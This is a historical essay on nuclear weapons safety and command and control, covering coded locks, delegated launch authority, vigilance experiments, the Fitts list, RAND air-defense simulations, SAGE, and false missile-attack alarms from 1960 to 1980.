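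The best-known story about this dispute is that Strategic Air Command set all the Minuteman codes to eight zeros, so that the locks would never delay a launch, and left them that way until 1977. Elliott repeats the story from one source but points out that eight digits do not fit any of the usual descriptions of these locks. The Air Force has denied the story. If it is true, the locks gave the missiles no protection for years while McNamara believed they were working.

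### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower had taken the opposite approach to the danger that an order to use nuclear weapons might not arrive. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft dated February 6, 1957, set out when American commanders could use the weapons on authority he had already given them. It built on a 1956 policy that let the president decide what to authorize in advance. Eisenhower approved an authorization of this kind later in 1957.

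Unlike positive control, advance delegation provides for the case in which the president is killed before giving an order. But a commander then has to decide whether the conditions have been met, and he might be relying on a false alarm. Even if his attack was a terrible mistake, it would be authorized, so it would not count as the kind of misuse Iklé wrote about.

Locks on nuclear weapons and delegated authority to use them can easily cancel each other out. A commander who has the authority but not the code cannot use the weapons. If he also has the code, the lock restrains only the people below him, and the president no longer has sole control over whether a nuclear war begins.

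### The trouble with launching fifty missiles

A lock inside a warhead does not prevent someone from launching the missile by mistake. John Rubel, who supervised research on strategic weapons at the Pentagon, later described discovering serious flaws in the plans for controlling Minuteman. The original design could only fire all 50 missiles in a squadron together, and commanders could not stop the sequence once it had begun.

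Rubel was also told that small power surges might mimic the pulses that operated the launch switches. In the worst case, an electrical fault could have launched the whole squadron. The Air Force had concentrated on making sure the missiles would leave their silos under attack, and had given much less thought to preventing an unwanted launch. After outside experts reviewed the system, the Pentagon paid for an expensive redesign that let commanders fire missiles selectively.

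This case shows why a small probability for each weapon can be misleading. The earlier calculation for 10,000 weapons assumed that each one failed independently, but fifty missiles connected to the same faulty control system could all have launched at once.

### One in a billion

By the late 1960s the government had several incompatible ways of stating weapon safety. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. Some agencies calculated the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened. Others multiplied this by the chance of an accident happening, which made the same weapon look much safer.

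Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter in a letter of March 1968. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear explosion must not exceed

- 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions
- 1 in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash.

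He also set a limit of 1 in a million on the chance of a nuclear explosion when the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash.

For ready weapons with large yields, the 1957 report had suggested a fallback limit of 1 in 500,000 for component failure. Walske's limit for normal conditions was 2,000 times stricter. His limit per accident was easier to apply because engineers no longer had to guess how often bombers would crash. But these limits, like the older specifications, did not cover human error or deliberate misuse.

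Engineers had to show that a weapon in an accident had less than a 1 in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. To show this with 95 percent confidence from testing alone, they would have needed about 3 million realistic accident tests without a nuclear explosion. They had only a few dozen real accidents to study, all different, and a new safety department at Sandia concluded that it could not calculate meaningful odds from them.

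The department's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts and found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that switches closed when they should have stayed open. The department then developed a design that depended less on guessing the odds. A barrier keeps electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon. Electricity can pass only through a strong switch, which responds to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other essential parts are deliberately weak, so that a fire destroys them and makes the weapon useless before the barrier or switch can fail.

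With this approach, engineers still have to predict correctly which part will fail first, but they can test their prediction in a laboratory. Installing the new parts in existing weapons was harder. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. Officials mostly delayed, according to the National Security Archive, and some were furious when Sandia showed them a board covered with burned components. One of the weapons that worried Sandia, a short-range missile carried by B-52s, stayed on alert bombers until 1990, when the defense secretary banned loading it in peacetime.

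## Laboratory experiments on people working with machines

Analysts who calculated the risk of a nuclear accident had to guess how often people would make mistakes. Meanwhile, psychologists measured how well people worked with machines on tasks such as watching a radar screen for hours or running an air-defense station during a simulated raid. They could change the conditions and count the errors, which nobody could do with a nuclear crisis.

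### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines, which showed up on radar as small blips. The radar observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, to investigate. The group he worked in became a Medical Research Council unit in 1944. According to the Council's *Progress Report* (1946), his other wartime work included improving RAF control rooms and testing how far drugs such as benzedrine could help servicemen.

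Mackworth built a device with a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand. The pointer advanced one step every second, with an occasional double step that the watcher had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, or about 1 in every 100 movements. The task required constant attention, though it looked easy.

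Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews, reports that detections fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. People who took the break recovered completely. Telling watchers how well they were doing also helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

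Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. They did worse overall but improved sharply after an hour, when the call came and the caller encouraged them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, since *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth also told some watchers that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but this made no difference either. That danger was imaginary, but performance also declined among the observers over the Bay of Biscay, who were in real danger.

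Many later experiments found the same pattern, usually with at least half the decline in the first 15 minutes. But the decline was small or absent when people had to watch 6 to 36 sources at once, although they missed many signals throughout.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. From the early 1960s they borrowed a method from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a signal from background noise from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. The first quantity is

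d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported),

where z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. In this invented example, a watcher's detections fall from 84 to 69 percent for two different reasons.

| Stage of the watch | Signals reported | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| Later, if the watcher has become more cautious | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
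| Later, if the watcher has become less perceptive | 69% | 2.3% | 2.5 |

A supervisor can ask a cautious watcher to report doubtful blips, but this produces more false alarms. Schelling described the same tradeoff for officers who might mistake a seagull for a bomber. A watcher who has become less perceptive needs a rest or a clearer display. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that their watchers had become more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of perception. According to the 2025 review, a bored watcher may also stop looking, which reduces both detections and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater caution and weaker perception.

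Mackworth's clock test gave watchers 36 signals an hour, while an operator watching for a nuclear attack might never see one in a whole career. People miss more signals when signals are rare, so the test probably understates how often such an operator would miss one, but no experiment could run at the true rate. Some evidence supports drills, since people who have trained with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare.

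### Ten psychologists and a list

By 1950 engineers could imagine an air traffic control system that ran itself. The Air Navigation Development Board, which worked with the Air Force, the Navy and the civil aviation authorities, paid for a study of what people should do in future systems. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led a group of ten psychologists, who visited control centers, surveyed 60 controllers and wrote a first draft during ten days in August. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four possible ways to divide the work, ranging from machines doing everything to people doing most of the critical tasks with the help of better displays and computers.

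One arrangement in between sounds like a sensible compromise. Machines control the traffic, and a person watches them and takes over if they fail. Fitts and colleagues thought this was one of the worst ways to keep a person alert. Their argument ran as follows:

1. A person with nothing to do for long periods becomes bored and inattentive, and may fall asleep. They cited Mackworth's experiments for this.
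2. An alarm can get the person's attention when the machine fails, but to make an intelligent decision the person also has to know where the aircraft are and what has happened in the last few minutes.
3. The person therefore has to follow the traffic all the time, and the job gives little encouragement to do so.

An alarm addresses only part of Wiener's time-scale problem, because it shortens the time needed to notice a fault but not the time needed to understand it. Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose the skill needed to fly without it.

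They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. On railroads, people already moved the traffic while automatic equipment guarded against collisions. The coded locks later used on nuclear weapons were the same general kind of device. Such devices work when somebody can write down exactly what people must not do, but an officer could not rely on a comparable rule to determine whether a radar warning was real.

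Fitts and colleagues stated their conclusion firmly, but they called it a hypothesis and suggested testing it in power plants and at military lookout posts. They acknowledged that people already monitored electrical substations, and that in some special cases people might be more dependable monitors than machines. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in the foreword that he did not expect everyone to agree that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines", but he thought research could settle the question. The caution was reasonable, since a person in a control room reads gauges and talks to colleagues rather than just waiting for a pointer to jump.

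The report is best known for a short list comparing people with machines.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognizing patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
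| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries were based on measurements. The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the plane once they could see their instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner. Fitts and his colleagues admitted that other entries were little more than informed opinion.

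Engineers later used the list as a rule for function allocation, the division of a system's tasks between people and machines. Under this rule, a designer looks up each task and assigns it to whichever side the list favors. Critics then attacked the list for assuming that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and for ignoring how a new machine changes the work that remains for people.

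Fitts and colleagues had not written such a rule. They compared people with "present-day machines" and said they could not foresee what engineers would build. They also wrote that a designer has to consider cost, training, maintenance and how long people can stay in the job. Part of the list is out of date because programs now recognize patterns very well, but that does not contradict a statement about the machines of 1951. De Winter and Dodou argue in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) that the list has survived because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a task when a machine does it better. They regard it as a theory of why engineers automate things rather than as a method for designing a system. That is a fair defense, but it gives little help in deciding who should control a weapon, because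 a country may want a commander to decide even if a machine is faster and more accurate.

Fitts and colleagues thought people might also cope with overload better than machines. In disasters, automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely under the load, and informed observers believed that human operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues proposed testing the idea. RAND soon began experiments that were relevant to it.

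### RAND's simulated air-defense station

Analysts predicting a weapon system's performance usually allowed for the people in it with a "degradation factor", a number that reduced the expected performance. In August 1950 the psychologist John Kennedy, then a RAND consultant, suggested studying the people directly. By late 1951 RAND had a Systems Research Laboratory in rented space in Santa Monica. Kennedy ran it with the psychologists William Biel and Robert Chapman and the mathematician Allen Newell, who later helped found artificial intelligence research.

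The experimenters built a working model of an air-defense station at Tacoma, Washington, with mock radar screens and parts of three early-warning stations. IBM machines calculated the paths of imaginary aircraft in advance. The crew did the same job as a real crew in the years before SAGE. *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II* (Newell, 1955) explains that the environment had to suit the task and give the experimenters enough control to collect useful data.

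The experimenters treated the whole crew as a system with feedback. If the crew wanted to defend its area and learned the results of each exercise, they expected it to change its methods when it fell short. They made the exercises harder as the crew improved.

*Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) reported that each of the four experiments involved about forty men and lasted six weeks. Marzocco's history of the project gives more varied figures. The first experiment, Casey, used 28 college students and ran from February to June 1952. The second, Cowboy, used an Air Force crew for about five weeks in early 1953. Cobra, in February 1954, also lasted five weeks and helped to train new RAND staff. Cogwheel, in June 1954, lasted only two weeks and was meant mainly to teach the method to Air Force officers.

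The crews learned surprisingly well, and the load they could handle rose several fold. Chapman wrote that they had learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it. A hypothetical example shows how much this can help. Suppose 50 aircraft appear, only 10 of them matter, and a full check takes two minutes of somebody's time. Checking them all takes 100 minutes. If a 15-second look is enough to pick out the 10 that matter, the crew needs

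50 × 0.25 + 10 × 2 = 32.5 minutes,

so the same people can handle about three times as many aircraft.

Ignoring some aircraft helps a crew only if it ignores the right ones. In the laboratory, the experimenters decided in advance which aircraft were dangerous. The crew's actions had little effect on the attacks, so the experimenters could calculate them beforehand, and the imaginary bombers never changed their tactics to exploit a crew's habits. Real attackers might disguise themselves as the kind of traffic that crews had learned to disregard. Wiener's objection to training a machine on war games also applies to crews, which can become very good at the game and still be unprepared for war.

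Chapman attributed the improvement to practice under realistic conditions and knowledge of results. Every crew had both, so the experiments could not show how much each contributed. Historians have also objected that the experimenters kept intervening. Marzocco's account supports this objection, linking the first crew's outstanding performance to innovations introduced during its training. The researchers' own paper, *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959), describes their work as a search, with mistakes, changes of method and new insights.

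This objection seriously weakens any claim that crews will reorganize themselves if left alone. It weakens the practical finding much less, because the airmen in Cowboy repeated the students' success. The Air Force could buy the whole package of exercises, reports and coaching without knowing which part produced that success.

RAND's researchers concluded more broadly that a complex system can perform as its designers want only if they plan for flexibility. Designers cannot know exactly what an attack will look like, and a fixed procedure may not suit the one that comes. People can find new procedures as they go, provided that designers leave them room to do so and managers show them the results. On this view, people can improve a system's performance instead of just degrading it.

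The same adaptability can be dangerous with nuclear weapons. Shortening procedures may save a radar crew the time it needs to intercept a bomber, but a missile crew that does the same may skip the check that would have revealed a false order. The two-man rule and the coded order depend on people not taking shortcuts. RAND's conclusion therefore applies best to finding out what is happening, where a crew can correct a mistake, and much less well to the final steps before a launch.

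### From experiment to training program

The Air Defense Command saw a use for the experiments almost at once. RAND briefed the command's headquarters in August 1952, and the command agreed to supply the crew for the Cowboy experiment. Fourteen of its officers, including its vice commander, came to watch. In May 1953 a joint study group recommended training crews across the country in the same way. Air Force headquarters wanted a trial in one region first, and the Air Defense Command chose the 27th Air Division, which covered southern California.

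The program put simulated attacks onto the radar screens that crews used every day. RAND's staff assembled a library of flight paths, and a computer worked out where each plane would appear on each station's radar. A camera recorded the blips on film, and a machine at the station transferred them from the film to the screens. Scripts and telephone calls supplied the rest of the situation. After an exercise, the whole team learned how it had done.

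The station at Boron, California, was the first to install the program, in August 1954. In the first field test, the Air Force found the equipment unsuitable unless RAND changed it. Senior officers still thought the training worked, and headquarters approved expansion to 152 sites in October, ten months before the equipment passed a second test. By May 1956, seven air divisions had the program, and each received two new exercises a month.

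The expansion shows that an institution adopted the idea, which did not happen with most RAND papers. It is weaker evidence that the training would have stopped a Soviet raid, since crews never faced one. Automation did not remove the need for training, because, as Marzocco noted, a SAGE center would need a crew of over a hundred, with more skill than the manual system required.

### Licklider's partnership

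J. C. R. Licklider thought that people and computers could work together much more closely than this. He was a psychologist at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts, and in 1962 he took charge of ARPA's office for computer research. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis", published in March 1960, he compared the partnership he wanted with the one between a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He did not count large semi-automatic control systems as partnerships, because their operators mostly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

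J. C. R. Licklider's evidence was a study of one person, himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours, but he soon found that he was mainly keeping records and had to settle for less detail than he had planned. He estimated that he spent about 85 percent of his thinking time getting ready to think. For instance, he once wanted to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech in noise. The experimenters had all measured the noise differently, so he spent hours converting their figures and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

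Licklider knew that he might not be typical, and one scientist's incomplete diary can't establish a figure for anyone else. But the estimate does show how much he stood to gain. If a computer did the preparation in a tenth of the time, the same work would take

0.085 + 0.15 = 0.235

of its original time, so he could do it about four times as fast. Even an instantaneous computer could make him less than seven times as fast, because his own 15 percent would remain.

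Licklider proposed that people should set the goals, suggest hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine searching, calculating and plotting, and test the hypotheses against data. People would also handle unusual cases for which the computer had no procedure. This division is close to the Fitts list, but Licklider wanted person and computer to work on a problem together, in a quick exchange, instead of dividing it up beforehand. The person would stay busy and so avoid the boredom of Mackworth's watchers.

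Licklider also disagreed with the list about whether people or machines are better at doing many things at once. Fitts and colleagues had described a person as a computer with one channel and credited machines with doing many things at once. Licklider wrote that the brain has many channels working in parallel, while a computer does one or a few simple operations at a time. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Fitts and colleagues were thinking of a person's attention and Licklider was thinking of the nervous system. Still, the disagreement shows how much such comparisons depend on what the psychologist decides to measure.

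Computers in 1960 could not yet work this way. A user typically took a problem to a programmer and waited days for a printout. Licklider pointed out that a battle would be over before a commander working like that had properly begun planning. He thought it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical military decision. He wanted machines that several people could use at once, with displays they could draw on and, eventually, speech. These machines would help commanders understand a situation faster, but could also encourage them to trust an analysis that nobody had time to check.

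Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of the work that people then thought only they could do. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. His own arithmetic suggests that the partnership might end because, as computers get faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the time a task takes, which makes it more tempting to leave the person out. He expected people to set the goals at least in the early years, but he did not discuss who would set them after that.

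## Air-defense and warning systems in service

While Licklider was writing about partnership between people and computers, the Air Force was installing SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which tracked aircraft and guided fighters and missiles toward hostile ones. From 1960 the Air Force also had radars to detect ballistic missiles. Several false alarms from these radars show what officers did when their equipment indicated that a nuclear war might have begun and nobody had told them it was a drill.

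### How SAGE divided the work

The finished SAGE system had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers, according to MITRE, the nonprofit that took over its engineering from Lincoln Laboratory. Each direction center ran the air battle in its sector and forwarded its data to a combat center. An article on Pocket describes the centers as four-story blockhouses with walls two meters thick. The 250-ton processors and their supporting electronics took up a floor of 2,000 square meters, and diesel generators supplied 3 megawatts. The crew worked at about 90 consoles.

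The table follows an aircraft through the system, based on that article and an encyclopedia entry, *Semi Automatic Ground Environment*.

| Step | What the machines did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Radar input | Radar stations sent their data to the center. | Little, if the equipment worked |
| Tracking | The computer combined the data into a track for each target. | Which tracks to examine, by pointing a light gun at the screen |
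| Identification | The computer displayed the track. | Whether the aircraft was unknown and should go to the weapons director |
| Weapon assignment | The computer worked out which defenses were within range. | Which defense to use, and whether to attack |
| Guidance | A teleprinter carried the order. Later, the system also updated the autopilots of some fighters and of Bomarc missiles in flight. | Nothing more at the center, though a fighter pilot could still look at the target |

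People still decided whether to call an aircraft unknown and whether to attack it, but they chose among tracks and weapons that the computer had selected. If the computer had mistakenly merged two aircraft into one track, the weapons director would have seen only one target. A Bomarc missile had no pilot, so the order to fire was the last human judgment before the missile reached its target.

SAGE mostly avoided the boredom that had worried Fitts and his colleagues, because its crews had ordinary air traffic to sort through all day.

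### Whether SAGE would have stopped a raid

SAGE opened one sector at a time. The Federation of American Scientists dates the start of SAGE operations at Grand Forks, North Dakota, to December 15, 1959. The Air Force closed that sector in July 1963, and it closed the center at nearby Minot after less than two years. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, an Institute for Defense Analyses history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, dates the completion of the basic system to December 1961. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* dates full operation to 1963 and says missiles had by then replaced aircraft as the main threat. Estimates of the total cost commonly range from $8 billion to $12 billion in the dollars of the time.

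SAGE could not stop a ballistic missile, and its centers could not survive a nearby nuclear explosion. In February 1959 the Air Force approved a plan for ten hardened centers, each of which could have run the air battle anywhere in the country. The Defense Department cut the number to seven and then decided that hardening cost too much. The Air Force canceled all of them on March 30, 1960. Wainstein and colleagues quote another historian as saying that SAGE was finished at about the time that plans for carrying on after its destruction became firm.

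No Soviet raid ever tested the system, but American and British bombers played the attackers in the Sky Shield exercises of 1960 to 1962. The results, which stayed secret until the 1990s, suggest that the defenses would have stopped no more than about a quarter of the bombers. SAGE was still incomplete during the first two exercises, so the results may understate what it could eventually do. Even so, a single hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, so a defense that let most bombers through would not have saved the country.

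The historian Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that SAGE mattered more as a model of centralized control than as a defense. In his view, SAGE made it seem natural for a few officers in a control room to watch and direct an entire war through a computer fed by distant sensors. Later command systems copied the arrangement, whether or not SAGE would have worked in a war.

The missile warning network supports Edwards's account because, like SAGE, it sent data from distant radars to computers and a central display in Colorado. But the Air Force ordered SAGE when bombers were still the main danger, and large projects with signed contracts often continue after their original purpose has become less important. Edwards explains well why the design spread, but less convincingly why the Air Force finished SAGE.

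### The moon over Thule

The Air Force first proposed a missile warning system in June 1955 but shelved it because three sites would have cost about $1.3 billion. It revived the plan within weeks of Sputnik. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Defense Command, explains that the new requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects. Planners apparently did not consider that the moon could also cause false alarms.

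The first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each antenna sent two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7. When an object passed through them, a computer estimated its path and where it would land. Engineers had planned a radar to follow individual targets, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Defense Department limited the budget and Thule opened without one.

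On October 5, 1960, days after the radar at Thule began limited operation, the moon rose into its lower beam. At the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, the alarm went to level five, the highest level at the time. After 20 minutes, the moon reached the upper beam too.

Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer did not predict any points of impact. Wainstein and colleagues write that Strategic Air Command did the same. The 20-minute gap also suggested a false alarm, because a missile's whole flight from the Soviet Union would take only 33 to 46 minutes. Neither history records when the decision was made. If the staff waited to see what happened in the upper beam, they took longer than the 15 minutes of warning that BMEWS was supposed to guarantee.

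Popular versions are much more dramatic. In one story, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Khrushchev really was at the United Nations that week, which made an attack less likely. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* repeats this story, but it also reports nearly 1,000 missiles and places the officers in Cheyenne Mountain, where NORAD did not yet have its headquarters. By contrast, Fryklund (1962) wrote in the Washington Star article *4-Minute Nightmare* that the radar had shown a single missile. Wright (2015) reports in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent. None of these details appears in Ray or in Wainstein and colleagues. The official versions are more reliable about the equipment, though an Air Force historian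 had a reason to make the night sound calm.

Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits Brainerd Holmes, who managed the radar project, with solving the puzzle. When someone telephoned him at home in New Jersey and described the signals, he realized that the pulses had traveled about 240,000 miles to the moon and back.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and it can mistake the echo of an old pulse for the echo of a new one. Radio waves travel 186,000 miles a second, so the round trip to the moon takes

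2 × 240,000 / 186,000 ≈ 2.58 seconds.

Suppose the radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds (an invented figure). By the time the echo returns, the radar has sent 64 more pulses, the last of them 0.02 seconds earlier. If the equipment matches the echo to that last pulse, it calculates a distance of

186,000 × 0.02 / 2 = 1,860 miles,

which is about right for a missile over the Arctic.

Engineers changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused some, and test equipment used to maintain the receivers caused others. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both beams until engineers modified the system again in July 1961. Each repair worked, but only against a cause that was already known. Wiener made the same complaint about failsafe devices a few years later.

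### Four minutes without Colorado Springs

Strategic Air Command in Omaha received the radar data through NORAD because Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send it directly. Each radar site had two separate communication routes to Colorado Springs. Thule used an undersea cable and a chain of radio stations, and the second of these routes was not fully working until September 15, 1961.

At about 5 a.m. one day that fall, lights on a board in Omaha indicated that something had happened to BMEWS. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, gives the date as November 24. According to Fryklund, the officers on duty understood at once that the Soviets might have destroyed the radar stations, since that would be a logical first move in an attack. They told their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to call the air-defense headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead as well.

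The officers knew that the crisis over Berlin was severe, but they had no intelligence reports of the Soviets preparing to strike. Intelligence also suggested that the Soviets had so few missiles and bombers that they could damage the United States but not destroy it, and that an attack would lead to the destruction of their own country. But the officers also believed that duplicate circuits made it impossible for all the lines to fail together. The only two explanations, an attack and an equipment fault, therefore both seemed very unlikely.

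Power did not wait to learn whether there had been an attack. He used the red telephone that connected him to every base to order all bombers on alert to taxi to their runways. After slightly more than four minutes the lines came back and it was clear that nobody had attacked, but Power's headquarters let the bombers keep moving. Twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of the command's bombers were waiting to take off, and he sent them back to routine alert.

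Power had chosen an action he could easily reverse. Even if he had launched the bombers, under positive control they would have returned home unless they received a further order, and Fryklund reported that officials would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before giving that order. A general commanding missiles under a launch-on-warning policy would not have had that margin.

The backup lines all met at one place, and the fault was there. Fryklund called this layout a design mistake, but officials refused to reveal the exact cause. Later accounts disagree about the cause. Disaster-Wise attributes the fault to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road near Colorado Springs, Mental Floss to an overheated motor at a Colorado relay station, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* to an AT&T switch. *Threatening Coincidence* also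 says that contact between an American bomber and a radar site averted a response, and it lists three radar sites, although the third, in England, did not open until 1963. Fryklund wrote closest to the event, and his account makes sense without the bomber contact.

### How much an alarm should count

An alarm can be very accurate and still usually be wrong, if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that on a given night the chance of a Soviet attack is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of peaceful nights. The chance that an alarm means an attack is then

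(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 percent.

In 10 million such nights there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and give 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. The inputs are invented, although BMEWS's designers did promise a 99 percent detection rate.

The example also shows how a figure like 99.9 percent can mislead. A system that gives no alarm on 99.9 percent of peaceful nights does not therefore have a 99.9 percent chance of being right when it does give one.

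Other evidence can greatly change the answer. The next table covers the same system under two added assumptions. A second, equally accurate sensor makes errors independently of the first, and the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 100 in a crisis.

| Situation | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| Alarm on an ordinary night | 9 percent |
| Alarm on an ordinary night, and the second sensor agrees | 99 percent |
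| Alarm on an ordinary night, but the second sensor shows nothing | 0.1 percent |
| Alarm in a crisis | 91 percent |
| Alarm in a crisis, but the second sensor shows nothing | 9 percent |

The equipment is the same in every row. An officer therefore has good reason to take an alarm much more seriously during a crisis than at other times, even if the moon caused it.

The independence of the sensors or lines matters just as much. In 1961 officers had to interpret silence. Suppose an attack would cut every line half the time, and each of four lines is out of order 1 percent of the time. If the lines fail independently, all four are down together only 1 time in 100 million, and the probability that silence on an ordinary night means an attack is more than 99.9 percent. If they all pass through one relay that is down 0.1 percent of the time, that probability is about 5 percent. Backup lines that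 shared a relay therefore gave officers who thought they were separate a strong but mistaken reason to believe an attack had begun.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two decades later the United States had satellites that detected the heat of a missile launch, as well as newer radars. If the early alarms had happened only because the equipment was new, they should have stopped by then.

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a software test that simulated a third world war with hundreds of artificial launch messages, according to the U.S. Space Force. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software on NORAD's computers that somehow passed simulated data to the live display, not to someone loading the wrong training tape, as newspapers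 had reported. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, six minutes passed before satellite data confirmed that the alarm was false.

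The failure was not entirely a surprise. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of money. GAO, Congress's audit agency, had also warned the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's computers. The Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the alarm.

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display in Omaha showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an investigation by two senators, reconstructed what followed:

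1. Strategic Air Command called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch.
2. The duty controller in Omaha sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.
4. The display then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.
5. The command posts conferred by telephone and agreed that the data were false.
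6. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off anyway, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The officers had reason to doubt the attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the attack followed no sensible pattern, and it appeared differently at different command posts.

The false warning came from a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages out of NORAD. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see the outgoing messages, so its own screens stayed normal. On June 6, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. This reproduced the false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

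Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour fits the alarm of June 3, 1980, better.

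Hart and Goldwater reported that in the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about odd signals and another 147, roughly two a week, about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. Two were the false attack warnings of November and June, and the others involved a falling rocket body and a real Soviet training launch. Officers had never called a conference at the highest level, which brings in the president.

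After June, NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and installed a display showing what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. In testimony, GAO put the cost of fixing the chip and the test arrangements at over $16 million. Five years later, GAO (1985) still found incompatible computers in the warning system.

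### Luck or good safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because they are complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving people little time to intervene. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

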